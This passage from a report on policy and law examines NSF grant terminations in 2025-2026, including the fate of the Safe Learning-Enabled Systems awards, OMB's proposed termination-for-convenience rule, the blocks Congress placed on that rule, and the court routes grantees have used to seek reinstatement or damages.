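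The UCLA case is even clearer, because NSF explained its reasons in court. NSF (2025) said in a filing that it "did not rely on the DEI-based content of any grant". Yet its letter to UCLA's chancellor used the standard wording that the awards no longer served NSF's goals or priorities. NSF thus used the same wording for a dispute with a university as for an objection to a research topic.

NSF suspended 65 computing grants at UCLA in one week, about three quarters as many as the 85 it terminated nationwide in April. The 65 included 17 grants in NSF's Computing and Communication Foundations division, with a face value of $8.7 million, according to Shan. UCLA Faculty Association (2025) lists 36 suspended grants in the computer science department, more than in any other department of the engineering school. The list also covers dentistry and public health, so it probably includes grants from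 agencies besides NSF.

The interruption at UCLA was short. NSF said it had reinstated the awards after the judge's August 12 order, according to CBS News' *Judge rules federal government must restore parts of UCLA's suspended research grants*. Research topic made no difference to whether computing researchers at UCLA lost or recovered their grants.

### What happened to the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards

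The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program is the best test of whether NSF targeted safety research, because safety was its whole purpose. A word search could also have easily found the 11 projects from its first round, which NSF announced in October 2023, within the period that Cruz's staff examined.

The table lists all 11, along with NSF actions at each university that could have affected a project regardless of its topic. An entry in the last column marks a possible but unconfirmed loss.

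| Universities | Subject | NSF action at the university |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting data unlike the training data | None known |
| Princeton | Safety monitor for robots and self-driving cars | None known |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Power systems in rare events | 18 Berkeley grants suspended, April 2026 |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Safety guarantees for learning by trial and reward | None known |
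| Pennsylvania | Robots that learn by trial and reward, with mathematical guarantees | None known |
| Harvard | Theory of generative AI safety | About 75% of research grants terminated, May 2025 |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Adapting safely to unexpected changes | None known |
| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Safe learning in unknown environments | 18 Berkeley grants suspended, April 2026 |
| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software | None known |
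| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Safety assessment of autonomous systems | None known |
| UCLA, Illinois | Safety of systems that generate sequences | 280 UCLA grants suspended, July 2025, then reinstated |

Seven of the 11 projects were at universities with no known action of this kind. The Harvard project probably lost its grant, given the share of grants NSF ended there. UCLA's part of its shared project may have lost about two weeks of funding. The two Berkeley projects were at less risk, since NSF suspended only 18 grants there.

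The Harvard and UCLA projects are also the two most relevant to AI safety nonprofits. It is almost certainly a coincidence that they were at the universities where NSF cut the most grants for reasons unrelated to research.

The Nebraska project is the most surprising of those that appear to have kept their grants. Its abstract includes a plan to "promote diversity" by giving "priority consideration" to students from underrepresented minority groups, a kind of preference NSF ruled out in April 2025. Yet GrantEngine lists an award with matching text and an end date of July 2027. This is probably the same first-round project under a new number, not a separate second-round award.

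NSF award numbers normally begin with the fiscal year of the application, so NSF seems to have issued the new number, 2612141, after September 2025, perhaps because a researcher had moved to another university. If so, NSF processed the award again with the diversity plan still in the abstract. GrantEngine, which sells help with applications, could have an outdated copy of the record. But if the record is right, NSF's screening was inconsistent, and a flagged phrase did not always end a grant.

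At least one second-round project also had years to run. CPS-VO lists a Georgia Tech award that began in October 2024 and is due to end in September 2027, though the listing might not show a termination. The project's abstract covers control theory and monitoring for unsafe behavior, and does not mention diversity, bias or misinformation.

Researchers in the program met for a workshop in February 2025, two months before the terminations began. Their report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), argues that safety is a good subject for public funding because it is hard to make money from, so companies give it a lower priority. If so, even an accidental cut matters, because companies may not pay for the same work.

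### Whether AI was a favored subject

The White House budget request for 2026 is the strongest evidence that the administration favored AI. It proposed keeping NSF's AI funding level while cutting the agency's total budget by $4.7 billion, or more than half, which would have roughly doubled AI's share of NSF spending. But the request concerned future funding and did not protect grants that NSF had already awarded.

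NSF also continued to fund new safety work. In September 2025, Cornell University began a three-year, $594,753 award, *Controlling Generative Models*, which according to its abstract will "advance the field of artificial intelligence safety". The same month, the National Academy of Sciences, a private nonprofit, began work on a $250,000 award, *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2026, the University of Colorado Boulder, where Fiesler had lost her AI literacy grant a year earlier, began a $600,000 NSF award for research on verifying AI-controlled physical systems.

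These three awards make it hard to argue that NSF had ruled out safety research, especially as the Cornell researchers openly used the word "safety". Three awards can't show how much safety research NSF funded overall.

Other decisions are evidence against the idea that AI was favored. Early in 2025, NSF dismissed about 10% of its workforce, with significant cuts in the computing directorate, according to the Computing Research Association's *Cuts to NSF and CISE Directorate Jeopardize American Leadership in Computing*. In June, NSF ended support for an AI institute whose tools people were already using.

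Amy McGovern, a meteorologist with a doctorate in AI, directs that institute. It is a collaboration of seven universities that uses AI to forecast dangerous weather. One of its systems predicts when cold water off Corpus Christi, Texas, will stun sea turtles, which then float to the surface and can be hit by boats. Officials use the forecasts to keep bay closures as short as possible, and rescuers use them to find the turtles. The institute also works on predicting hail and hurricanes.

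NSF told McGovern by email that it would not renew the institute's funding. The institute had received $20 million and expected another $20 million over the next five years, as Riddle reported in *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project* (2025). McGovern did not lose unspent money from an existing award, so the case doesn't belong in a count of terminated grants. But the expected $20 million was almost half the value of all 85 computing grants that NSF terminated in April.

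The White House budget office told NPR that the program had "wasted taxpayer funds to place climate change hysteria in AI models". Kevin Johnson, a program officer who had recently left NSF, didn't know why the agency had cut the institute but thought it might have been preparing for a smaller budget. He said the threat of cuts had already affected decisions in his own division.

Both explanations could be right. An agency that expects to lose half its budget has to cut some projects, and a weather project is an easy choice when the White House is hostile to climate research. If the budget office's explanation is accurate, the administration's support for AI did not protect a project that used AI for a purpose the administration disliked.

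## What lets an agency end a grant midway?

Section 200.340 of the Uniform Guidance lets an agency end an award that no longer serves its goals or priorities, even if the grantee has done good work and followed every rule. NSF took the key phrase in its 2025 termination notices from these rules. In May 2026 OMB proposed broadening this power to end awards, but Congress has blocked that change until December 11, 2026.

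### The grounds for termination

eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination* currently gives four ways for a grant to end early. The agency can terminate it if the grantee breaks the award's terms, or if both sides agree. The grantee can withdraw by giving written notice. Finally, the agency can use other termination terms in the award, including one for an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". NSF's notices repeated this agency-priorities clause almost word for word. A university that passes grant money to a nonprofit has the same powers over the subaward.

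OMB's *Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2020) introduced the clause that lets an agency end a grant that doesn't match its priorities. The clause took effect that August, three months before most of the revision's other changes. The 2020 wording, preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 200.340 Termination* (2023), made such a mismatch a separate ground for termination. In 2024 OMB moved it under the ground that covers the award's own terms and conditions.

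The move gave grantees a new argument. Under the 2024 wording, an agency seems to need a termination term in the award itself, and it must state all such terms "clearly and unambiguously". A grantee whose agreement doesn't mention priorities can argue that the agency never reserved the power to end the grant on that ground. If the agreement only cites section 200.340 as a whole, the two sides can dispute whether that is clear enough. OMB (2026) has since acknowledged that agencies included different termination terms in their awards, and that this caused confusion about which ones applied.

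Agencies have mostly applied each OMB revision to awards they issued after it took effect. NSF announced the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards in 2023, so those grants presumably carry the 2020 wording unless NSF has since amended them.

Both versions limit the clause to what the law authorizes. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) explains that the statute that created a program takes precedence over federal regulations, which take precedence over agency guidance and the terms of the award. An agency therefore can't use the clause to withhold money that Congress has ordered it to pay, such as a state's share of a formula grant.

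Research grants are harder, because Congress usually leaves the choice of projects to the agency. When the statute doesn't mention termination, OMB argues that the power to choose projects includes the power to reconsider them, as long as no statute limits it and the grantee had clear notice. A grantee can reply that Congress authorized the agency to make awards but not to take them back.

### Priorities adopted after the award

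Many of the grants that NSF cancelled in 2025 had matched its priorities when it signed them. The agency then changed its priorities and applied the new ones to existing grants. The main legal dispute about the clause is whether it allows this.

OMB maintains that an agency can end a grant because its priorities have changed, under both the 2020 and the 2024 wording. In its view, priorities can change because elected leaders direct it or because the agency has learned something new. The phrase "no longer" gives this reading some support, since an award that once served an agency's priorities can stop doing so when they change. A research grant may also outlast a president's term, and voters might reasonably expect a new administration to have some control over the unspent money.

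The opposing argument is that a researcher who signs a four-year agreement can check the project against the agency's current priorities but can't know what a future administration will want. If any later change in priorities is enough to end the grant, the agency has promised very little. The Supreme Court has held that when Congress attaches conditions to federal money, it must state them clearly enough for states to accept them knowingly. OMB accepts that this principle generally applies to agencies' conditions too, but argues that a clear termination clause gives grantees enough notice of the risk, even if they can't predict which future priority their project will conflict with.

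Another argument comes from the president's August 2025 order on grants, which told agencies to add broader termination terms. Crowell & Moring's *Grant Slam* (2025) says the administration "effectively concedes" that most existing agreements did not already give it this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because to prevent lawsuits a government may write down a power it believes it already has. It is stronger for terminations in the "national interest", a phrase missing from both the 2020 and the 2024 clauses, than for terminations based on agency priorities.

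### What a grantee can claim, and whether it can appeal

A terminated grantee can recover its allowable costs up to the termination date. It can also recover some later costs from commitments it properly made before that date and not in anticipation of the termination. For example, a nonprofit that had signed a year's lease on computers for its project could probably charge the remaining rent if it couldn't cancel the lease. It would need the agency's permission to charge for a new commitment, such as hiring a researcher after the notice arrived. The grantee must make every reasonable effort to stop spending.

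Whether a grantee can appeal to the agency depends on why the agency ended the grant. If the agency alleges that the grantee broke the rules, it must give the grantee a chance to object. It must also report a termination for a serious breach on SAM.gov, the government's database of contractors and grantees, where other agencies can see it for five years. If the agency ends a grant because it doesn't fit the agency's priorities, it doesn't have to hear an appeal unless another law requires one, which is why NSF could refuse appeals in 2025.

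OMB defends this difference by saying that grantees can't easily offer evidence about an agency's current priorities. That is a good answer when the agency has understood the project and no longer wants it, but it is less convincing when the agency has relied on a word search, because a researcher who wrote "bias" in the statistical sense can supply the information the agency lacks.

The Berkeley researchers whose grants NSF suspended in April 2026 should have stronger formal rights, because NSF accused them of failing to disclose foreign funding. Any grantee can also try to sue. OMB expects lawsuits over terminations to go to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, which hears monetary claims against the government.

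### Executive Order 14332

President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, on August 7, 2025, a few months after NSF's main wave of terminations. The order opens with complaints that federal grants had paid for drag shows in Ecuador and training doctoral students in critical race theory. It also cites a claim that more than a quarter of NSF's new grants in 2024 went to DEI and other "far-left" causes.

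The order made two main changes to discretionary grants, where the agency chooses the recipients. Senior political appointees must review proposed awards before the agency issues them. Agencies must also include a right of termination for convenience, which lets the government end an agreement even when the other side has done nothing wrong. Government contracts have long included this right. The order required OMB to add it to the Uniform Guidance, with some exceptions.

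Thompson Grants' *Sneak Preview* reports that David Skorton, president of the Association of American Medical Colleges, objected that the order "opens the door for politics to override science" and argued that biomedical research depends on stable and predictable funding. The same argument applies to any project that takes several years to produce results.

### What OMB proposed in May 2026

OMB and 41 other agencies published the proposed rule on May 29, 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 32198). They allowed 45 days for comments and planned for the rule to take effect on October 1.

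Under the new test, an agency could end a discretionary award whenever it decided that doing so was in its own interest. For example, the award might not fit the national interest, the agency's priorities or the program's goals, and OMB doesn't intend its list of reasons to be complete. The agency would judge all three "as they exist at the time of the termination", which would settle the argument over later priorities in the government's favor, at least for awards that contain those words. Agencies would have to include the new power in nearly every discretionary award.

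The main exceptions are grants the recipient is legally entitled to, such as formula grants and disaster recovery money. Trade agreements and some Commerce Department awards, including those under the CHIPS Act, are also exempt. A typical NSF research grant would not qualify for any of these.

The proposal would require agencies to give grantees a little more explanation than NSF did in 2025. A termination notice would need a brief summary of the reasons, and OMB wrote that citing only the termination clause would not be enough. But one explanation could cover a whole class of awards, so an agency could still send the same letter to hundreds of grantees. The proposal would also state outright that agencies need not hear appeals except in cases of noncompliance.

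The proposal would give agencies a new power to suspend work for up to 90 days, or longer if the grantee agreed, without alleging a violation. The agency would then have to let work resume or terminate the award. The time limit wouldn't help grantees in the Berkeley researchers' position, because the proposal leaves suspensions for alleged violations under separate rules.

Some of the changes especially affect nonprofits with subawards. A university could end a subaward in its own interest, although OMB, which is considering narrower wording, says such a decision must not conflict with the federal interest. Universities would also have to ensure that subrecipients did nothing that could significantly damage the reputation of the university, the agency or the federal government. If a subrecipient's conduct risked such damage, the university would have to consult the agency about ending the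 subaward. An AI safety group that publishes criticism of the government's use of AI could look like a risky partner under that rule.

### Political review before an award

The same proposal would add the president's review requirement to the Uniform Guidance. One or more senior appointees at each agency, or people they designate, would check that every discretionary award was consistent with the law, agency priorities and the national interest. Where relevant, an award would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Appointees could not approve awards that promoted racial preferences, illegal immigration or "anti-American values", among other things.

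Agencies could still use expert reviewers, but only as advisers. Appointees would have to use their own judgment and could not "routinely defer" to the experts' recommendations. A safety proposal to NSF could therefore win strong reviews and still fail because an appointee thought it did little for the president's agenda.

Parts of the proposal could also help small nonprofits. OMB wants agencies to fund a broader range of recipients and to write calls for proposals that let newcomers compete with institutions that win year after year. When proposals are otherwise equal, agencies would favor applicants with lower overhead rates, and many small groups have less overhead than a large university. OMB also encourages multi-year awards for stability, though the new termination power would make them less dependable.

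Other provisions would make ordinary research harder. Grantees would generally need advance approval to charge for publication costs or conference travel. They could not spend federal money on collaborations with certain foreign countries or organizations, including those the government designates as adversaries, unless a statute or the agency allowed it. That could affect safety researchers who want to work with colleagues in China.

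### How contracts differ

OMB justifies the new power largely by comparing grants with procurement contracts. The government can already end a contract for convenience when that is in its interest, and it can order a contractor to stop work for 90 days. A contractor whose contract is ended this way can recover the costs of completed work and reasonable expenses of closing the contract down. OMB calls its plan for grants similar but "not identical", and the biggest difference is who decides what the contractor or grantee receives.

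| | Grants under the current rule | Grants under OMB's proposal | Procurement contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination without fault | The award no longer serves program goals or agency priorities | Termination is in the agency's interest, including under its latest priorities | Termination is in the government's interest |
| Suspension without fault | No separate provision | Up to 90 days, or longer by agreement | Up to 90 days, or longer by agreement |
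| Costs after termination | Earlier commitments that qualify, and others the agency authorizes | Largely the same, after the grantee submits a statement of its costs | Reasonable termination expenses |

Under the proposal, a grantee would send the agency a certified statement of its costs, with supporting documents. If it had made commitments that it couldn't cancel, it would have to explain why. The agency could then choose whether to pay further costs that arose after the termination, and it could weigh the request against its own priorities. Unlike a contractor, who has a right to claim a settlement, a grantee would often depend on the agency's discretion.

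Contractors can also allow for the risk of termination in their prices and profits, while grantees generally can't keep any profit from a federal award. SecureBio, which sells tests to NIST under a procurement agreement, is probably better protected than a nonprofit that does similar work under a grant. The comparison supports OMB's claim that the government needs flexibility, but it also suggests that grantees should get more compensation than the proposal offers.

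### OMB's case and the objections

OMB argues that the government shouldn't have to keep paying for a project after deciding that the money would do more good elsewhere. For example, a tool for studying AI models might become obsolete in the second year of a four-year grant, and few people would want the government to fund it to the end. OMB considered stricter screening before awards and closer monitoring afterward, but concluded that neither could replace the power to stop projects midway.

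Most of OMB's examples are political rather than technical. They include DEI programs, "AI-powered social media censorship tools" and NSF grants that Senator Cruz's committee flagged in its 2024 report. OMB repeats the report's estimate that projects on DEI and similar subjects rose from 0.29% of new NSF grants in 2021 to 27% in 2024. The committee's keyword search had errors, so the 27% is weak evidence of how much money NSF wasted.

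Supporters have made a similar case in the press. In *House Weighs Senate Funding Bill*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, O'Neil (2026) presented the rule as a continuation of DOGE's campaign against "wasteful spending".

The American Council on Education's *Senate Spending Bill Would Temporarily Block OMB's Federal Grants Overhaul* (2026) reports more than 50,000 public comments and calls them "overwhelmingly negative". The comments are a poor measure of wider public opinion, since people who depend on grants had the most reason to write, but those people also know best how a cancellation affects a project.

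Opponents object to political review and easier cancellation. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) argues that the rule would politicize decisions to award and end grants. An online letter-writing campaign, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, says the rule would also weaken independent peer review and make it harder for researchers to work with colleagues abroad or attend conferences.

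OMB replies that an agency would still have to give a reason, obey the statute behind the program and defend its decision if a grantee sued. These limits would rule out some abuses, but the test would still be based on the agency's own interest, and a grantee would find it hard to prove that a termination went against that interest.

### Section 157 and the December 11 deadline

Congress blocked the rule before it could take effect. On August 2, 2026, Senate appropriators announced a bipartisan stopgap bill that would keep the government open and block the grant rule, according to Roll Call's *Senate's funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). The House had passed its own stopgap without the block. The Senate passed its version 90 to 6, and the House accepted it 370 to 48 on September 1, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). President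 Trump signed it the next day.

Section 157 of that law bars the rule through December 11, 2026. ACE noted that the Senate's text would also have blocked a final rule that OMB issued before the bill became law. Colette Delawalla, who leads the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, told AIP that the vote was "a win" but only a "first step".

The law left the existing agency-priorities clause in place, so agencies can still end grants on the ground that NSF used in 2025. They can presumably also still follow the executive order when they review proposals and draft new awards. For current grantees, the block mainly prevents the rules from getting worse.

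In November, supporters of the block began asking Congress to renew it. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, urged scientists to write to their representatives. Sam Berger of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities said in Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned* (2026) that Congress should add "a whole range of guardrails" to its next spending bill. In early December, the letter-writing campaign still warned that none of the proposed funding bills contained a block.

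That changed on December 8, three days before the deadline, when the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) announced a new stopgap bill that also includes full-year funding for military construction, veterans' programs and Congress. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would change the date in section 157 to March 19, 2027. If the bill becomes law, opponents of the rule will gain another 14 weeks. A permanent block would need separate language, which Congress could add to a full-year spending bill or pass as its own law.

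If the block lapses, OMB would still have to publish a final version of the rule before it could take effect, and it has promised to consult tribal governments before publishing. The new termination power would then appear in new awards. It could also reach older ones, because OMB wants the rule to cover awards that agencies amend after it takes effect. A grantee that accepted an amendment to add another year of funding might have to accept the new termination clause too.

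## Can a grantee get the money back?

Some grantees have gotten their money back. NSF cut off roughly 2,000 grants in 2025 and has probably restored about 600 of them. Most of the restored grants were at the University of California or Harvard, where researchers or the university had won court orders. Other grantees have to bring their own cases, and two Supreme Court decisions in 2025 made it much harder to get a terminated grant restored. Many can now only ask for compensation.

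### Two courts with different powers

Nobody can sue the federal government unless Congress has agreed to that kind of lawsuit. Two laws matter most for grantees. One is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), under which a federal district court can set aside an agency's decision if it was unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means the agency had no reasoned basis for it. The APA does not cover claims for money damages.

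Under the Tucker Act, the Court of Federal Claims hears contract claims against the government. It can award damages if an agency broke a grant agreement. But it generally can't restore the grant or make the agency resume funding, as the law firm Feldesman explains in *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026).

A terminated grant could fall under either law. The grantee usually complains that the agency acted without a good reason, which sounds like an APA claim, but the grantee wants money promised in an agreement. Judges decide which court should hear a case by asking where the grantee's rights come from and what kind of relief it wants. The case belongs in a district court if both come from a statute or the Constitution, and in the Court of Federal Claims if they come from the agreement.

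As a small exception, district courts can also hear contract claims of up to $10,000, according to a footnote in the Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump*, the main appeals court decision on NSF's terminations. That amount might cover a nonprofit's last unpaid invoice, but not the rest of a research grant.

### The two Supreme Court orders

In Department of Education v. California (April 2025), the Supreme Court let the department stop paying education grants that a district court had ordered it to keep paying. The majority reasoned that the Administrative Procedure Act does not let a district court enforce "a contractual obligation to pay money", and that such cases belong in the Court of Federal Claims. Because the Court issued this emergency order before the case was fully decided, lower courts disagreed about how far to follow it.

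One of those disagreements reached the Supreme Court four months later. A district judge in Massachusetts had struck down NIH's internal guidance against funding DEI and certain other topics, along with the grant terminations based on it. The grants were worth $783 million, according to Howe, a reporter for SCOTUSblog. On August 21, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), the justices paused the part of the ruling that restored the grants but left in place the part that struck down the guidance.

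Both votes were 5 to 4, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote in each. Four justices would have left the whole ruling in force, and four would have paused all of it. Barrett treated the challenges to the guidance and to the terminations as separate claims. People often challenge agency guidance in district courts, she wrote, and guidance doesn't become a contract just because it concerns grants. The terminations were different because the judge had ordered NIH to pay sums due under particular agreements.

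Chief Justice John Roberts thought this division made little sense. He argued that if the district court could strike down the guidance, it could also undo the terminations that resulted from it, especially since the government had called the two remedies "inseparable". Justice Neil Gorsuch disagreed, arguing that an order cancelling a termination is in practice an order to pay the grant.

Barrett replied to Roberts that striking down guidance does not by itself restore the grants an agency ended under it. That is a fair legal point, but it means a grantee can prove that the policy behind its termination was unlawful and still not have a grant. The grantee may also have to bring its cases one after the other, because the Court of Federal Claims can't hear a claim while another court is considering a case based on substantially the same facts. Barrett was not sure that the two NIH claims overlapped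 enough for this rule to apply.

The majority also made it harder for poor grantees to get emergency help from the courts. The researchers had said they could not continue their projects without federal money. The majority took this as a sign that the researchers could not repay the government if it eventually won, and counted it in favor of stopping the payments. A small nonprofit with little savings would face the same problem.

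### The University of California researchers

In April 2025, NSF, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) sent form letters ending the grants of six University of California researchers. The researchers sued on June 4. On June 23, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ordered the three agencies to reinstate the grants while the case continued.

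The order covered two overlapping classes of researchers across the university's campuses. One was researchers whose grants the agencies had ended by form letter, without an explanation specific to the grant, and the other was those who had lost grants because of the president's orders against DEI.

The government asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to pause Lin's order. The judges refused on August 21, hours before the Supreme Court issued its NIH decision. They then reconsidered and paused the order for the form-letter class.

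On May 26, 2026, the Ninth Circuit issued its full ruling and reached the same result. It reversed the order for the form-letter class because those researchers made almost the same claim as the NIH grantees. They said the agencies had acted arbitrarily and should resume paying the grants. The judges held only that the district court probably had no power to consider whether the form letters were adequate, and did not decide that question themselves.

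The researchers' one good argument against this result was that they had no contract with the government to sue on, because universities, not individual researchers, sign federal grant agreements. The Ninth Circuit replied that some of the NIH plaintiffs had been in the same position and that this had made no difference to the Supreme Court.

Judge Morgan Christen agreed and added a separate opinion about people paid through someone else's grant. Christen wrote that the Court of Federal Claims might refuse to hear their claims because they have no contract with the government, but that this would not give a district court the power to hear them instead. Some researchers may therefore have no court in which to argue that an agency ended their grant for no good reason.

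### Why the First Amendment claim survived

The other class kept its order because its members relied on the First Amendment, which prevents the government from punishing people for their opinions. Researchers have that constitutional protection whatever their grant agreements say.

The government did not dispute that the agencies had ended these grants because of views the researchers seemed to hold on DEI or environmental justice. It argued that this was allowed, since nobody has a right to a subsidy. Past Supreme Court decisions give that argument considerable support. In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the court let the government fund family planning projects on the condition that they didn't promote abortion. In National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley (1998), it let the endowment consider "general standards of decency and respect" when choosing artists to fund.

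The Ninth Circuit accepted that the government can decide what its programs are for and can end a program altogether. But the agencies had kept their programs and cut individual grants because of what the grantees seemed to believe. The judges cited Finley's warning that the government may not turn its power over subsidies into "a penalty on disfavored viewpoints". They also relied on Rosenberger v. University of Virginia (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that a university could not deny a Christian student newspaper money that it gave to other student groups.

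The government appealed to the Supreme Court. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* argued that the warning in Finley was about agencies that use grants to control what people say outside the funded project, and that the researchers could still say what they liked at their own expense. The department added that the First Amendment "obviously" would not stop a president from ending grants that advocate racial superiority, and that the same rule must apply to DEI.

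The department also had a strong point about Rosenberger. In Finley, the Supreme Court distinguished the two cases because artists compete for grants, while the student money was open to every group. The Ninth Circuit answered that the artists had challenged a general rule, not a decision about a particular grant, and that the justices had left open how to treat challenges to particular decisions. Both readings are reasonable. The researchers' position is probably easier to defend for existing grants than for new applications, because NSF had already chosen their projects on merit.

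On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal. It gave no reasons and no justice publicly dissented, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). The refusal doesn't mean the justices agreed with the Ninth Circuit, and the government could try again after a final judgment. For now, lower federal courts in the western states have to follow the ruling, including those in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety nonprofits are based.

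The sums at stake were fairly small. The NSF and NEH grants in the case had about $59 million left to spend when the agencies ended them. Daily Bruin's *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration's appeal regarding UC grant suspension* (2026) puts the grants at $150 million, a figure that probably includes money the researchers had already spent. EPA left the case by agreeing to settle in July 2026, about 15 months after it sent its termination letters.

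### UCLA's suspended awards

When NSF suspended 280 grants at UCLA in late July 2025, Lin's June order already covered the researchers, so they did not need to file a new lawsuit. On August 12 she ruled that the suspensions violated the order, and NSF then restored the grants, about two weeks after suspending them.

UCLA researchers with NIH grants waited longer. Lin's June order applied only to NSF, EPA and NEH, because none of the original six researchers had lost a grant from another agency. After their lawyers added new plaintiffs, Lin extended the order on September 22 to grants from the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, and from the defense and transportation departments. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration's grant suspensions* (2025) reports that the extension restored more than $500 million. The government's appeal of the extension was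 on hold while the main case continued.

The August order for UCLA later lost much of its legal support. NSF said it had not chosen the UCLA grants for their DEI content, so the researchers' protection must have come mainly from the form-letter class, and the Ninth Circuit has since reversed the order for that class. But in a separate case in November 2025, Lin barred the government from freezing more of UCLA's research grants or threatening to do so.

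### Rulings on mass freezes

Grantees have done better challenging a general freeze on payments than challenging the termination of a particular grant. On January 28, 2025, a group of states sued over OMB's plan to pause federal financial assistance. On March 16, 2026, the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, unanimously upheld most of an order blocking the freeze, even though OMB had long since withdrawn the memo that announced it. Chief Judge David Barron reasoned that withdrawing "the piece of paper" had not ended the dispute because the states were challenging the policy itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Halt on White House Spending Freeze Upheld by First Circuit* (2026).

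But the First Circuit also held that the district court could not order the government to pay the states the money it had withheld. The states would have to seek that money in the Court of Federal Claims.

The states that sued NSF in a federal court in New York over its own cuts had less success. In August 2025, Judge John Cronan declined to order NSF to restore the grants while the case continued, partly because claims for the money probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. In May 2026, NEH grantees won a permanent order in the same court covering a whole class of grants, but the government has appealed the order.

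The most useful precedent for a small organization may be a case in Rhode Island, where several nonprofits sued after agencies froze grants under two large infrastructure and climate laws. On August 7, 2026, the First Circuit held that the agencies had probably acted unlawfully because they had not considered how grantees relied on the money. The government had argued that it didn't need to consider this because many of the agreements allowed termination. The judges rejected what they called a "freeze first, ask questions later" approach, according to Venable's *First Circuit Allows Broad APA Relief Against Federal Funding Freeze* (2026).

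The First Circuit struck out the part of the district court's order that told the agencies to pay. It still let the court forbid them to rely on the freeze, which would probably lead to payments in many cases. But Guillén (2026) reported in *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* that the agencies had already terminated some of the grants. An agency that loses a case over a freeze can therefore still end the grants one by one, and the grantees would then have to deal with the Tucker Act.

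Two other cases could improve grantees' chances. In July 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts held that the administration could not use a change in policy to rewrite the terms of existing grants and then cancel them, according to Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*. Harvard's case is now before the First Circuit, where the judges at a hearing seemed to doubt the government's argument that the case belonged in the claims court, Law360 reported. Harvard originally won partly on First Amendment grounds, so a victory on appeal might not help grantees who can't make that argument.

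### How many NSF grants came back

By August 29, 2025, Grant Witness had marked 417 NSF grants as possibly reinstated. UCLA's 280 suspended grants probably made up about two thirds of these, and many of the rest were presumably at other University of California campuses that Lin's June order covered. The September ruling in Harvard's case would add nearly 200 more if NSF restored all of Harvard's grants.

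That makes about 600 grants restored, or 30% of those NSF had cut off, and leaves about 1,400 not restored. This fits the tracker's funding figures reasonably well. Its June 2026 total of $762 million in lost funds is about $540,000 per unrestored grant, close to the average for cancelled grants in August 2025. The count is an estimate because the 417 reinstatements were unconfirmed.

| Grants | Cut off | Order to restore them | Wait | Later developments |
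|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, from NSF, EPA and NEH | Mostly April 2025 | June 23, 2025 | About two months | Upheld for DEI-related grants, reversed for the form-letter class |
| UCLA, from NSF | Late July 2025 | August 12, 2025 | About two weeks | Further freezes barred in November 2025 |
| UCLA, from NIH | Late July 2025 | September 22, 2025 | Nearly two months | Government's appeal on hold |
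| Harvard, from NSF and other agencies | May 2025 | September 2025 | Nearly four months | Appeal before the First Circuit |

All of these grants were at large universities, and reinstatement seems to have been rare outside those universities. Reinstatements also slowed sharply after 2025, and in the week of March 23, 2026, Grant Witness found no reinstated NSF grants. It listed California, Massachusetts and Texas as the states with the most disruption. Grantees in Texas had no court order like those that helped researchers in the other two.

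### A small nonprofit in both courts

Suppose an AI safety nonprofit held the $800,000, three-year award from the earlier example, and NSF ended it with a form letter like those sent in 2025. The unspent $300,000 would have paid for a little over 13 months of work at the planned rate. The nonprofit could consider four kinds of claims.

| Claim | Court | Could it restore the grant? | Main difficulty |
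|---|---|---|---|
| NSF ended the grant because of a viewpoint | District court | Yes | Proving NSF's motive |
| NSF gave no proper reason for ending the grant | District court | Probably not since August 2025 | The court probably can't hear it |
| NSF's general policy is unlawful | District court | Not by itself | The termination may stand even if the policy falls |
| NSF broke the grant agreement | Court of Federal Claims | No, damages only | Showing a breach and a loss |

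The First Amendment claim is the strongest, but few technical safety projects could use it. A study of why language models give inconsistent answers contains no view that NSF might want to suppress. The nonprofit might still have a case if NSF had misread its proposal. The Ninth Circuit referred to "perceived" viewpoints, so a researcher who used "bias" in the statistical sense could argue that NSF had mistaken the project for DEI work. That would be hard to prove, because NSF did not match its search terms to particular grants.

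If the nonprofit had good evidence, it could get an order quickly. The California researchers got theirs less than three weeks after suing. The researchers' class includes only people at the University of California, so the nonprofit would need its own case, but it could join with other grantees to share the work. In the Rhode Island case, the legal group Democracy Forward represented the nonprofits.

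The money would take longer to arrive. Because NSF pays in arrears, the nonprofit would have to restart the project before it could send a new bill. The government could also ask a higher court to pause the order. The California case took more than 17 months from the first filing to the Supreme Court's refusal, longer than the 13 months of work left on this grant.

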